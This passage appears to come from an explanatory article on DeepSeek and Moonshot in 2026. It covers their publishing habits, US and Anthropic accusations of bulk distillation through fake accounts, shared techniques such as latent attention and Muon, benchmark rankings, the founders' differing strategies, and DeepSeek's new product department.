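Chinese labs still differ from the leading American ones in how much they publish. A Chinese lab that publishes its methods can expect to find some of them, improved, in a competitor's next report, as Moonshot did when DeepSeek refined Muon. The American labs use the public literature but publish little about how they build their best models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described the whole market as similarly split between cheap, adaptable Chinese models and expensive, closed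 American ones.

### The charge of distillation

American officials say the Chinese models also draw on American ones. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying subscriptions to American AI services in bulk and training their own models on the answers. This is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. V4's on-policy distillation is a separate matter because DeepSeek used its own specialist models as teachers.

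Anthropic made a similar accusation in a 2026 post about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million conversations with its models from more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to the summary in the *‘DeepSeek’ directory* on Gwern.net.

If the charge is true, it could also explain similarities between K2.6 and V4. Two models that learned from the same American model could write code, use tools and reason in similar ways even if their makers had never read each other's papers. The boundary between open Chinese labs and closed American ones would also be less clear, because the Chinese labs would have learned from the American companies' models without their consent.

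Distillation can't account for the techniques that passed between the two labs, because a closed model's answers don't reveal how its attention works or which optimizer trained it. The papers on latent attention and Muon explain these techniques in detail. Distillation mainly supplies training data, while these techniques make training and running a model cheaper, so a lab could benefit from both. 송 (2026), in *중국 AI랩, 엔비디아 칩 제한에도 어텐션 연산 줄여 비용 5분의 1로 미국*, a Korean report on the accusation, cites experts who credit more of China's progress to efficiency, including cheaper attention. Test scores can't show how much each contributed.

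### The two labs by December 2026

Both labs remained near the top through the autumn. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth overall, three points behind the best American model, and DeepSeek second in its cybersecurity test, according to 박's Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). American companies have since released stronger models.

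雷峰网 contrasts Yang's "taste" with Liang's "restraint". Yang argued at the January summit that intelligence isn't a uniform product like electricity. People disagree about what makes a model good, which leaves room for models with different characters. Liang wants DeepSeek to concentrate on reasoning, agents and continual learning, and considers 3D and video generation a distraction from building human-level AI. Moonshot made 3D design the main selling point of K3.1 Pro in October. Some developers then objected that the more complex examples depended on other companies' 3D generators, and within days Moonshot published a guide to how the model uses such tools.

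The labs have become more alike in how they deal with users. Moonshot had always been better at presenting its technology to the public, while DeepSeek relied on its papers and its reputation among developers. In October, DeepSeek set up a product department under Cui Tianyi, who had spent almost nine years at the trading firm Jane Street. The department's main product is DeepSeek Harness, software for running agents. By 4 November, it had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plugins from outside developers. The department now has to maintain plugins and answer complaints, and it may have to compete with DeepSeek's researchers for the same engineers.
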